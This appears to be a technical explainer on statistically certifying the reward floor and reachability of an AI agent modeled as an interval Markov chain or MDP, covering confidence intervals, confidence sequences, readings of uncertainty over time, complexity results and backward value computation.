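The table applies all four methods to 1,000 steps from Working, of which 870 stayed in Working, 100 led to Recovering and 30 led to Broken. Each transition is allowed an error probability of 0.00625. Weissman's bound covers the row's three transitions together, so it is allowed the sum of their error probabilities, 0.01875.

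| Method | Working to Broken (30 of 1,000) | Staying in Working (870 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.084 | 0.816 to 0.924 |
| Bernstein | 0 to 0.063 | 0.818 to 0.922 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.017 to 0.048 | 0.838 to 0.898 |
| Weissman | 0 to 0.084 | 0.816 to 0.924 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure probability is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's, and its lower end is above zero. For this transition, it needs about 600 samples to reach a half-width of 0.02, compared with 7,200 for Hoeffding's. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's formula remains useful for planning because it gives a sample size before anyone has seen the data.

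Weissman's bound is the same as Hoeffding's here because the row has three next states. With more next states, the permitted distance grows roughly with the square root of their number. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), a survey and comparison of these methods, therefore recommends estimating each transition separately. It favors Clopper-Pearson or the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which is slightly narrower for probabilities near one half. It also shows that a method Badings and others developed in 2023 for grouping continuous states produces a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

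Several familiar interval formulas are not safe for a certificate. The Wald interval, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, has zero width when the count is zero, so it assigns probability zero to any failure missing from the log. The Wilson interval without its correction reaches the stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities, and may fall short for the agent's true probability. Bayesian intervals are valid only relative to a chosen prior distribution.

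A prior can also enter through the estimate at the centre of the interval. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the counts with a prior to form this estimate, then applies Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality applies to the raw frequency, so if the prior moves the estimate away from that frequency, the interval has to be wider by the size of the shift. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Hoeffding intervals with a point estimate and with an interval-updating method that Suilen and others proposed in 2022. All three approach the true probabilities as the data grow, but only the Hoeffding intervals have a finite-sample guarantee.

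### Spending the error where it matters

The model's structure can allow larger shares of the error budget. One probability in the Broken row determines the other, so the example needs seven shares instead of eight. This helps less with three next states, because the third probability combines the errors of the other two. The rows are also independent of each other, so each share can be slightly larger than if the errors were added up.

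Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much such changes reduce the number of samples needed to estimate every probability to a given precision on standard test models. Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced it by a factor of 1.28 on average, the rule for two next states by 1.05, and independence by 1.01. The gain from Clopper-Pearson is smaller than in the example above because their calculation has to allow for a probability of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality performs best.

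Ignoring probabilities that cannot affect the property saves many more samples. When the question is whether a system ever reaches a goal, many transitions do not affect the answer, such as those after the goal or those inside a group of states that can all reach one another with certainty. On nine test problems of this kind, all the improvements together cut the samples needed for a given precision by factors from 2 to 134. In the best case, the number of samples fell from 61,140 to 455.

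The running example would not benefit. Its states can all reach one another, but the long-run average reward depends on how much time the agent spends in each, and so on every row. An engineer could still give larger shares of the error to the states that affect the floor most, but has to choose those shares before seeing the data used for the intervals. Otherwise, the choice can bias the result.

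### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

The formulas so far assume that the engineer fixes the number of samples in advance. In practice, people often collect some data, compute the floor, and collect more if the result is too loose, stopping once the interval is narrow enough. The stated confidence then no longer applies, because the decision to stop depends on the same data that produced the interval.

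Each 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true probability. Recomputing the interval at ten evenly spaced points as the sample grows raises the chance that at least one misses to roughly 19 percent. If sampling tends to stop when the interval misses, the final interval will miss more than 5 percent of the time.

Kueffner and colleagues (June 2026) construct a case in which the final interval is always wrong. An agent has to complete two tasks in a row. It completes the first with an unknown probability $p$ and always completes the second, so its overall chance of success is $p$. The procedure tests the first task many times and the second so rarely that the interval for the second task's success probability still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for overall success then runs from 0 to $U$, where $U$ is the upper bound for the first task. If the user asks for an interval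 narrower than a width that happens to equal $p$, the procedure stops only when $U$ falls below $p$, which leaves the true value outside the interval.

The procedure is certain to stop eventually because of the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its true value as data accumulate. The half-width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but the largest deviations of the average shrink more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln N/N}$, so they repeatedly exceed the half-width. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for a true probability of one half and a small enough permitted error, Hoeffding, Bernstein and Clopper-Pearson intervals each have zero chance of being correct at every sample size.

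This certainty may matter only for enormous samples, because the double logarithm grows so slowly. For Hoeffding intervals at the example's error level, the typical largest deviations reach the half-width only at sample sizes with more than a hundred digits. A miss can happen by chance much sooner, but Kueffner and colleagues report that they could not make existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably. For the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval, they cite earlier work showing that the stopping procedure lowers the confidence below the stated level for some settings.

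A certificate must rest on a valid proof. Kueffner and colleagues list seven earlier methods that repeatedly sample, estimate and solve a model, and find that the correctness proofs of six fail because these methods allow the full error probability in every round. One of the six, published by Agarwal and others in 2022, handles long-run average reward. The seventh, published by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger in 2019, divides the error probability among the rounds, although its original program had a bug in this step.

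Even an engineer who never looks at the results early can run into a mild form of the problem. A one-week log has a fixed length, but the number of visits to each state depends on the observed transitions. If the agent stays Broken for longer than usual, the log will contain more samples from Broken. A formula that assumes a fixed $N$ therefore does not quite apply.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

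A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(p\in C_N\ \text{for every } N\big)\ge 1-\gamma.$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees only that $\Pr(p\in C_N)\ge 1-\gamma$ for each $N$ separately. With a confidence sequence, the engineer can look at the data as often as desired and stop for any reason without losing the coverage guarantee.

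One way to build such a sequence is to divide the error over time as well as over transitions. The engineer gives the $i$-th check an error of $6\gamma/(\pi^2 i^2)$, and these shares add up to $\gamma$ over infinitely many checks. In the running example, with a check after every 100 samples, the Hoeffding half-width at 1,000 samples rises from 0.054 to 0.074.

The share of the error probability given to each check must not shrink too fast. If each check gets half the share of the one before, and the checks come every 100 samples, the interval's half-width never falls below about 0.059, however much data the engineer collects. The 2019 method also halves the share at each check, but it avoids this limit by doubling the number of samples between checks.

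Other confidence sequences use the connection between one sample size and the next. One of them tests every candidate value $q$ for the unknown probability. Before each new observation, it predicts the outcome from the data so far, and then compares how well that prediction and $q$ each fit what happened. If $x_i$ is 1 when the transition occurs and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p_{i-1}$ is the prediction before step $i$, the running score is

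$$M_N(q)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat p_{i-1}^{\,x_i}(1-\hat p_{i-1})^{1-x_i}}{q^{x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}.$$

The score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against $q$. If $q$ is the true probability, the bets are fair and the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches $1/\gamma$ is then at most $\gamma$, by Ville's inequality. The method discards a value $q$ once its score exceeds $1/\gamma$, and the remaining values form an interval.

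A variant averages over many possible predictions. After 30 failures in 1,000 steps, it gives an interval of about 0.012 to 0.059. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a sample size fixed in advance was 0.017 to 0.048, so allowing sampling to stop at any time makes the interval about 50% wider. The wider interval is still much narrower than Hoeffding's.

Kueffner and colleagues extend this test to a whole row. They divide the error among the states and actions rather than among single transitions, and keep every row the test has not yet rejected. These rows form a curved set instead of a box of intervals, but a simple one-dimensional search finds the lowest expected value the set allows, which is all the model checker needs at each step of its calculation.

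The comparison covered 20 methods on 15 models from public collections for testing model checkers. Most of the models describe communication protocols, and others include a Mars rover and agents moving on a grid. They have between 62 and about 345,000 states. Each method had to bound the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, with 90 or 99 percent confidence, and sample counts were averaged over ten runs. The 2019 method needed about 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, and the whole-row test needed 1.3 times as many. On a model of two stations that share a network channel, the 2019 method used about 390,000 samples and the whole-row test about 21,000.

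Confidence sequences account for only part of the fiftyfold saving. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and a slower division of the error, the old procedure needed only 5.9 times as many samples as the best method. The required precision also varied widely between models, from 0.05 to 0.9, and a bound of 0.9 on a probability gives very little information. None of the tests covered long-run average reward, though the statistical part of the method does not depend on the property being checked.

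### Transitions that never appeared

More data narrows the interval for a transition that the engineer knows about, but a transition that nobody has seen or thought of is harder to deal with. Suppose the three-state agent has a one-in-a-million chance per step of corrupting its own memory, after which it never earns a reward again. Its long-run average reward is then 0, yet a log of 10,000 steps has a 99 percent chance of containing no trace of the problem.

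A deadline would make the risk manageable. If 10,000 steps from Working never led outside the three listed states, we can be 95 percent confident that the probability of such a move is below about 0.0003 per step. Over 100 steps from Working, the probability of at least one such move is then at most 3 percent. Over unlimited time, a permanent failure with any positive probability per step is certain to happen. This is why Kueffner and colleagues state that finite samples cannot give a general guarantee for infinite-horizon properties unless the engineer has further knowledge.

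One form of such knowledge is the support of each row, which the engineer may be able to determine from the agent's program or the rules of the environment. A possible transition may still have a count of zero, and then the lower end of its interval is also zero. *Robust Parameter Learning* notes that the usual algorithms can handle such intervals when they compute the probability of reaching a goal. Such intervals need more care when computing long-run average reward, since the floor can jump when a lower bound reaches zero.

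The alternative is to assume a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$, meaning that every transition is either impossible or has at least this probability. Meggendorfer et al. and Kueffner et al. then infer the support from the data by adding up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the next states already seen. Once the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so no other next state is possible.

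This can take a lot of data. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and the Clopper-Pearson intervals for Working, the lower bounds add up to only 0.93 after 1,000 samples, and it would take almost 50,000 to pass 0.99. A direct calculation needs fewer samples. A row has at most 100 next states with a probability of 0.01 or more, and the probability that 1,000 samples miss any particular one is at most $0.99^{1000}$. The probability of missing at least one is therefore at most $100\times0.99^{1000}\approx0.004$. This also counts toward the total allowed error probability.

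*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds statistical upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal without estimating the transition probabilities. It stores only a few numbers for each state and action, and relies on a known minimum transition probability and limits on the number of states and actions. The algorithm shows that such bounds are possible, but Kueffner and colleagues describe the number of samples it needs as astronomical even on toy examples.

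A minimum probability is easy to find in a hand-written protocol model, where it is the smallest number in the file. It can be harder to find for an AI agent that calls outside tools, because a rare outage might happen once in a thousand calls or once in ten million, and nobody may know which. A list of possible failures is often easier to defend than a lower bound on their probabilities.

### Certifying that the agent reaches a target

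In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (October 2026), Akshay, Bansal and Mahla studied the same obstacle for an agent with a fixed policy. They asked whether samples can show that the agent reaches a target with probability 1. For the three-state agent, the target might be Working, and the property would then mean that the agent always recovers in the end.

Their proof of this property is a function $V$ that gives each state a non-negative number, a kind of distance to the target. At every state outside the target, the number must fall on average by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon>0$:

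$$V(s)\ge \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,V(s')+\varepsilon.$$

Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, the agent cannot stay away from the target forever. In a finite model, such a function exists exactly when the agent reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

Akshay and colleagues first show that no procedure is guaranteed to find a correct $V$, or to check a proposed one, within a number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the desired confidence. Suppose that from some state the agent moves to the target with a tiny probability $q$ and otherwise stays where it is. Until the move to the target appears in the data, the state looks like one the agent can never leave. If $q$ is one in a million, it takes about three million samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the move, and this number grows without limit as $q$ shrinks.

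Knowing a minimum probability removes this obstacle. The procedure estimates a model from samples and takes $V$ to be the model's expected number of steps to the target, so $V$ falls by an average of 1 per step in the model. If $B$ is the largest value of $V$, then $V$ is also valid for the true system as long as the total error in the estimated probabilities is below $1/B$. The result assumes that the model is finite, that the policy depends only on the current state, and that the agent reaches the target with probability 1 from every state of the true system.

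The running example easily meets this condition. With probabilities near the middle of the intervals, the expected time to return to Working is about 1.9 steps from Recovering and 3.3 from Broken, so $1/B$ is about 0.3. The proof needs the condition only for rows outside the target. With 1,000 samples per state, Hoeffding's intervals limit the total error in each row to about 0.107, which is below 0.3, so they show that the agent always returns to Working, provided the list of three states is complete. The impossibility result does not rule this out, because it concerns a sample size guaranteed in advance to be enough for every possible system.

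A guarantee that covers every system with a given minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$ requires far more samples. If the target is up to $D$ steps away, Akshay and colleagues guarantee that an error of $(p_{\min}/2)^D/D$ is small enough. For $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $D=3$, this is about $4\times10^{-8}$, and Hoeffding's inequality would require more than $10^{15}$ samples per state. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on $D$ is unavoidable.

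Their experiments suggest that the condition is often stricter than necessary. They computed $V$ on seven models and then changed the transition probabilities slightly. $V$ remained valid in all seven cases, although the condition held in only four. In a model with 100 states, a single rare transition raised the longest expected time to more than 10,000 steps, so the condition failed by a wide margin, but $V$ still fell by at least 0.958 per step. However, the experiments tested particular changes to the probabilities, not the worst that the data allow.

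## Deciding how the unknown probabilities may change over time

The intervals limit the transition probabilities out of each state, but they don't specify whether those probabilities stay the same on every visit. Suppose the three-state agent, when in the Working state, breaks with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. That probability could be 0.03 forever, 0.02 at night and 0.04 by day, or higher whenever the agent has just recovered from an error. For some properties, the floor is lower if the certificate has to cover all of these cases.

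### Three readings of one interval model

T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguish three ways to read the same sets of rows. Let $\mathcal P_s$ be the set of rows that the intervals allow in state $s$, and let $x_0,\dots,x_t$ be the states the agent has visited so far. The row at step $t$ always has to lie in $\mathcal P_{x_t}$, and the readings differ in what else it may depend on:

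$$\text{fixed: } P(x_t,\cdot)\qquad\quad \text{time-varying: } P_t(x_t,\cdot)\qquad\quad \text{history-dependent: } P(\cdot\mid x_0,\dots,x_t).$$

Under the fixed reading, each state has one row of transition probabilities that never changes. The real system is then an ordinary Markov chain in which only the transition probabilities are unknown. Papers on imprecise Markov chains call this assumption repetition independence.

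Under the time-varying reading, the row of transition probabilities may change at each step, but the whole schedule is fixed in advance. The row at noon can differ from the row at midnight, but the schedule is completely independent of what the agent does. This reading also covers an environment that varies at random, such as the weather, as long as the agent has no influence on it. Each course the weather could take is one schedule, and the agent's average reward over schedules cannot be lower than its reward under the worst one.

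Under the history-dependent reading, the next row of transition probabilities may depend on every state visited so far. The set of allowed rows still depends only on the current state, a condition called epistemic irrelevance. De Cooman and colleagues use this reading and call such a model only "superficially Markov". Only this reading allows for a mistake in the choice of states. If the state leaves out something that matters about the past, the true probabilities depend on the history, but the bound still holds as long as they stay within the intervals.

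Each reading allows everything the one before it allows, so the lower expectation can only fall as nature gains freedom:

$$\underline E_{\text{history}}[f]\;\le\;\underline E_{\text{time}}[f]\;\le\;\underline E_{\text{fixed}}[f].$$

The upper expectations run in the opposite order.

Research on robust MDPs usually distinguishes only two cases. Suilen and colleagues explain that under static uncertainty, nature must use the same transition probabilities whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose them again at every step. Iyengar introduced these terms, and Nilim and El Ghaoui independently made the same distinction, calling the models "time-stationary" and "time-varying". Suilen and colleagues describe a dynamic nature as having no memory, whereas Grand-Clément lets it use the whole history.

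Computer scientists who study interval chains use a third pair of names, from *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2006). In an "uncertain Markov chain", the environment picks a chain once, at the beginning. In an "interval Markov decision process", it picks a row before every transition and may base its choice on the whole path so far. Other papers use "interval MDP" for a model in which the agent chooses actions, so readers can't tell from the name alone which reading a paper or program uses.

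| What nature may do | Imprecise Markov chains | Robust MDPs | Sen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one row per state | Repetition independence | Static uncertainty | Uncertain Markov chain |
| Follow a schedule | Complete independence | Dynamic uncertainty, without memory | No separate name |
| React to the whole history | Epistemic irrelevance | Dynamic uncertainty, with memory | Interval Markov decision process |

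### Two attempts at one task

The three readings give different results in a small example. An agent attempts a task from a state called Ready, returns to Ready and attempts the task a second time. The probability of failure from Ready is between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent is gathering examples for training another system, and a success and a failure make a useful comparison, so it earns a reward of 1 if exactly one attempt fails and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of exactly one failure.

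If the failure probability is a fixed number $p$, the agent can fail and then succeed, or succeed and then fail, and each order has probability $p(1-p)$. The total is

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.50, and smallest at either end of the interval, where it equals $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$.

If the probability may change with time, the first attempt fails with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, whatever happened on the first. The probability of exactly one failure is

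$$p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2.$$

This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so the extremes occur where both probabilities are at an end of the interval. If both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, the result is 0.18, as before. If one is 0.1 and the other 0.9, it is $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$. The range is therefore 0.18 to 0.82.

If the second probability may depend on the first outcome, let it be $a$ after a failure and $b$ after a success. The probability of exactly one failure becomes

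$$p_1(1-a)+(1-p_1)\,b.$$

Nature can now set $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, which makes the second attempt repeat the first as often as possible. Both terms then have a factor of 0.1, so the total is 0.10 for every $p_1$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the second attempt tends to reverse the first, and the total is 0.90. The total therefore ranges from 0.10 to 0.90.

A certificate that assumes a fixed failure probability would give a lower bound of 0.18 on the expected reward. But if a failed attempt leaves damaged files behind, so that the next attempt usually fails too, the true expected reward could be as low as 0.10, even though every failure probability lies in the interval.

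Some other properties of the same two attempts have the same floor in all three readings. The probability of at least one success is lowest when each attempt fails with the highest allowed probability, 0.9, which gives $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Failure on the second attempt lowers this probability whatever happened on the first, so nature gains nothing from a schedule or a memory. By contrast, to minimize the probability of exactly one failure, nature must make the second attempt as likely as possible to fail after a failure and to succeed after a success, which a single row for Ready cannot do.

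### When the readings agree

The readings give the same bound whenever nature has one row in each state that is worst at all times and after every history. For discounted reward this is always true if the uncertainty is rectangular. Suppose each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the reward one step earlier, with $\gamma<1$, and let $v(s)$ solve

$$v(s)=r(s)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s').$$

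If nature fixes the row that attains the minimum in each state, the agent's expected discounted reward from $s$ is exactly $v(s)$. A nature with a memory can do no better. Whatever row it picks, the reward at this step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $v$ at the next state is at least $v(s)$. Applying this inequality $n$ times gives

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r(X_t)\Big]+\gamma^n E\big[v(X_n)\big]\ \ge\ v(s),$$

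and the second term vanishes as $n$ grows. The full discounted reward is therefore at least $v(s)$ under every reading.

Grand-Clément proves this for MDPs when the agent's policy is stationary. The set of allowed rows must be closed, as it is for intervals that include their end points. Otherwise there may be no worst row to hold fixed. He also shows that when nature chooses each row independently for every state and action, the best robust policy has the same guaranteed value whether the rows are fixed or change over time, so optimizing against changing rows does not lower the guarantee.

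*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) proves the matching result for reachability, the probability of ever arriving at a target. Its wider reading lets a real system contain several copies of one model state, each with its own row. This makes the set of allowed systems much larger, but the smallest and largest reachability probabilities stay the same. Earlier algorithms assumed one fixed row per state, so the proof also shows that their exact reachability bounds hold when the rows may change.

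The agreement can fail when there is a deadline, because the worst row may depend on how much time is left. T'Joens and De Bock give an example with two states, which we can call Available and Maintenance. From Maintenance the system always returns to Available at the next step. From Available it moves to Maintenance with an unknown probability $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the system starts in Maintenance and is needed three steps later. It will be Available after one step, so to be in Maintenance after three, it must stay Available at the second step and move at the third. With a fixed $q$ this has probability $(1-q)q$, which is never above 0.25, so the system is Available after three steps with probability at least 0.75. If $q$ may change with time, it can be 0 at the second step and 1 at the third, which lowers the bound to 0.

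T'Joens and De Bock note that the time-varying and history-dependent readings always give the same expected reward at a single time and the same average reward up to a given time. This is because such a reward depends only on the current state and the remaining time, and a schedule can account for both. All three readings also give the same long-run average reward, under a condition on which states can reach which others.

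The three-state agent also avoids the problem with deadlines. However many steps remain, the worst-case value of starting in Working is at least that of starting in Recovering, which is at least that of starting in Broken. The worst-case probabilities therefore always make Working as unlikely as possible and Broken as likely as possible. From Recovering, for example, the agent moves to Working with probability 0.50, stays in Recovering with probability 0.35 and moves to Broken with probability 0.15. The same rows are worst at every step, so all three readings give the same floor on the total reward over any number of steps.

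Whether fixed and changing probabilities give the same worst-case reward also depends on rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If they are linked across states, a changing environment can be worse than any fixed one, even for discounted reward.

### How memory enters the calculation

A model checker often has to add memory to a model before it can evaluate a property. The usual method for ordinary Markov chains, described in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018), pairs each state with the state of a small automaton that tracks how much of the property has been fulfilled. The probability that the property holds then equals the probability of reaching certain groups of states in the combined model.

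With intervals, this step can change whether the unknown probabilities are treated as fixed. In the example of two attempts, the automaton splits Ready into three copies: before the first attempt, after a failure and after a success. If the program gives each copy its own row, the failure probability can depend on the first outcome. The program will then return 0.10 to 0.90 even if the engineer meant the probability to be fixed. That range is still valid for a fixed probability, but it is wider than necessary. The same issue arises when an agent's policy has a memory, since the memory must also be part of the state.

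To obtain the range 0.18 to 0.50, the program must force the three copies to share one row. The calculation then multiplies the unknown $p$ by itself, as in $2p(1-p)$, so choosing the best row one state at a time no longer works.

Sen and colleagues studied how hard it is to check properties under the two readings when the properties are written in PCTL, a formal language for statements such as "the probability of reaching a goal is at least 0.9" and their combinations. They found that the readings can give different verdicts when a property contains at least two probability statements. For example, the claim that the next attempt fails with probability at most 0.5 or succeeds with probability at most 0.5 is true for every fixed $p$, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and so cannot both exceed 0.5. Under their interval-MDP reading, each statement must hold on its own for all of nature's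 choices. A failure probability of 0.9 refutes the first statement and 0.1 refutes the second, so the claim is false. The verdicts differ because nature may choose a different row for each statement, not because the probabilities change over time, since the claim involves only one attempt.

For the fixed reading, Sen and colleagues turn the question into a system of inequalities in which the unknown transition probabilities multiply the unknown probabilities of success. An algorithm can solve the system using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model, which puts the problem in the class PSPACE, but it may need exponential time. They prove that the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method.

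For the interpretation in which nature chooses new probabilities at every step, Sen and colleagues check an MDP where nature picks among the corners of each state's set of allowed rows. A set can have exponentially many corners, so they again proved only a PSPACE bound. *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) lowered the bound to coNP, which means that when a property fails, there is a short proof of the failure that a program can check quickly. The paper also covers a richer language for specifying whether an event happens infinitely often.

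| Reading | Any probability thresholds | Thresholds of 0 and 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rows | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE | In coNP |
| Fixed rows, known support | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE | Polynomial time |
| New choice at every step | In coNP | In coNP |

The last column covers questions such as whether the agent is certain to recover eventually. If the support is known, the answer is the same in every allowed chain, so the program needs to check only one. If the support is unknown, the polynomial method does not apply.

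These results apply to the hardest properties the languages can express. Checking a single reachability probability is much easier. In slides on interval chains, Sproston credits a polynomial-time method to two groups, including Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013, *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*). The method requires intervals that include their endpoints.

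Some programs search for good values of the fixed probabilities without a guarantee of finding the best. In *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains*, Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell maximize the probability of a property by expectation maximization, a statistical technique that improves a guess step by step. Bart and colleagues point out that this kind of search can settle on values that are better than all nearby ones but not the best overall. An engineer who used such a search to find the worst case could miss it and report a reward floor that is too high. The wider reading avoids this danger for a reward floor because its exact minimum is also a valid lower bound for fixed rows.

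### Whether nature sees the agent's action

When the agent still has choices to make, the result can also depend on whether nature picks the row before or after seeing the agent's action. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action $a$ leads to an outcome worth 50 with probability $x$ and to one worth 100 otherwise. Action $b$ leads to the outcome worth 100 with probability $x$ and to the one worth 50 otherwise. The number $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same for both actions.

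If nature sees the action first, it answers $a$ with $x=0.9$ and $b$ with $x=0.1$. Either way, the expected reward is

$$0.9\times50+0.1\times100=55.$$

If nature must commit to $x$ before the agent acts, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the actions. Each outcome then has probability one half for every $x$, and the expected reward is 75. If nature chooses $x=0.5$, the agent cannot expect more than 75, so 75 is the value of the problem.

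The agent needs to flip the coin to get the higher value. If it always takes $a$, it can be sure of only 55, because nature can choose $x=0.9$ without seeing the action. The result of the flip also has to be unpredictable to whatever determines $x$. A web service that adjusts its behaviour after receiving the agent's request corresponds to a nature that sees the action before choosing $x$. If $x$ instead describes which of two servers was already overloaded when the agent chose between them, nature chose $x$ before the agent acted.

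The gain from 55 to 75 also depends on the actions sharing the same $x$. If each action had its own $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9, nature could choose 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$ in advance, and the value would be 55 whether nature or the agent moved first. An interval MDP gives each action its own intervals, and Grand-Clément proves that the order of moves is then irrelevant. To claim the value of 75, an engineer has to show both that the actions share an unknown cause and that this cause cannot react to the agent's choice.

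When actions are linked, it can also matter whether an agent learns. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which. After each attempt it returns to the start. If the arrangement is fixed, the agent can learn from its first attempt which action is right and use it from then on. If nature may rearrange the actions before every attempt, past results don't help the agent predict the next one, and the best success rate it can guarantee is one half, by tossing a coin to choose.

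This benefit of learning disappears if the fixed arrangement can also lie anywhere between the two extremes. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with an unknown probability $p$ from 0 to 1, and the second does so with probability $1-p$. In the worst case, $p$ is 0.5, so both actions are equally good and learning doesn't help. An agent that adapts may still do much better than its floor in most environments.

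### Choosing a reading

A safe rule is to start with the history-dependent reading, because its floor also holds if the rows are fixed or follow a schedule. For discounted reward and reachability, this floor is no lower than the one those narrower readings give. If the floor is high enough, the engineer can stop there. In other cases a narrower reading may give a higher floor, but it adds an assumption to the certificate that the engineer has to defend with facts about the system.

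The fixed reading suits a simulator whose program does not change, or a physical device whose wear is negligible over the period studied, provided the states capture everything that affects the next step. The time-varying reading suits influences that change regardless of what the agent does, such as the time of day or a supplier's software update schedule. Users, competing agents and services that limit frequent callers need the history-dependent reading because they react to what the agent has done. A model that groups continuous values into regions also needs it, because the exact position within a region depends on the path that led there.

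No assumption about how the probabilities change over time can correct intervals that exclude some of the true transition probabilities. For example, suppose an agent breaks with probability 0.01 at night and 0.05 during the day. The estimate from a log covering both equally will be about 0.03, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from the earlier log, 0.017 to 0.048, contains neither true value.

Data can sometimes replace an assumption. In the example of two attempts, the engineer can count how often the second attempt fails after a failure and after a success, and give each case its own interval. Suppose both intervals run from 0.3 to 0.6, while the first attempt still fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of exactly one failure is then at least

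$$0.1\times(1-0.6)+0.9\times0.3=0.31,$$

even if the second attempt depends on the first.

Without such data, the engineer should assume only what is needed to show that the requirement is met. If the expected reward must be at least 0.15, the history-dependent floor of 0.10 is too low, but the time-varying floor of 0.18 is enough. The engineer then has to argue that the first outcome does not affect the second attempt, for instance because the agent starts each attempt in a fresh copy of its environment. This argument holds even if the task is harder in the afternoon than in the morning.

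## Computing bounds on probabilities and accumulated reward

A program computes a lower bound by working backwards. It finds the worst value of each state when one step remains, uses these values to find the worst values when two steps remain, and continues until it has covered the whole period. Because the intervals are rectangular, it can find the worst row for each state separately.

### The lower and upper transition operators

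Let $f$ give a number for each state, such as its reward. The lower transition operator $\underline T$ replaces each number with the smallest expected value that $f$ can have at the next step, and the upper operator $\overline T$ replaces it with the largest:

$$(\underline T f)(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')f(s'),\qquad (\overline T f)(s)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')f(s').$$

In the running example, the rewards of Working, Recovering and Broken are $r=(1,0,0)$. One step ahead, this gives $\underline T r=(0.80,\,0.50,\,0.20)$ and $\overline T r=(0.92,\,0.70,\,0.40)$. Applying the operator $n$ times gives the bounds for $n$ steps ahead. For example, the lowest probability that a Working agent is Working again two steps later is

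$$0.80\times0.80+0.15\times0.50+0.05\times0.20=0.725.$$

The result is exact when nature may choose new rows at every step, as Troffaes and Škulj assume.

### Finding the worst row

Each use of the operator requires the worst row in each state. With intervals, a program can find it by sorting. The survey by Suilen and colleagues gives the algorithm:

1. Sort the possible next states from the lowest value to the highest.
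2. Give each next state its lower bound. The spare probability is 1 minus the sum of these lower bounds.
3. Go through the sorted list and raise each probability to its upper bound until the spare probability runs out. The last state to receive any may get only part of what its interval allows.

The result is the worst row because moving probability from a state with a lower value to one with a higher value raises the expected value. To find the best row, the program sorts the states in the opposite order.

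Trying every corner of the set of allowed rows instead quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a row has 21 next states, and each probability lies between 0.5/21 and 1.5/21. A counting argument that Bahmani and colleagues use gives 3,879,876 corners for this set, while the algorithm only has to sort 21 numbers.

### Three steps of the running example

Suppose the agent starts in Working and we want its total reward over three steps, including the current one. Let $v_n(s)$ be the lowest expected reward over $n$ steps from state $s$. Then

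$$v_1=r,\qquad v_{n}=r+\underline T v_{n-1}.$$

With one step, the values are 1, 0 and 0. With two steps, nature makes Working as unlikely as possible at the next step, so the values are

$$v_2(\text{Working})=1+0.80=1.80,\quad v_2(\text{Recovering})=0.50,\quad v_2(\text{Broken})=0.20.$$

For the third step, the algorithm sorts the next states by these values: Broken, Recovering, Working. In the Working row, the lower bounds are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.80 in that order, which leaves 0.13 to spare. Broken takes 0.04 of this and reaches its upper bound of 0.05. Recovering takes the remaining 0.09 and reaches 0.15. Working stays at 0.80. The floor is therefore

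$$v_3(\text{Working})=1+0.80\times1.80+0.15\times0.50+0.05\times0.20=2.525.$$

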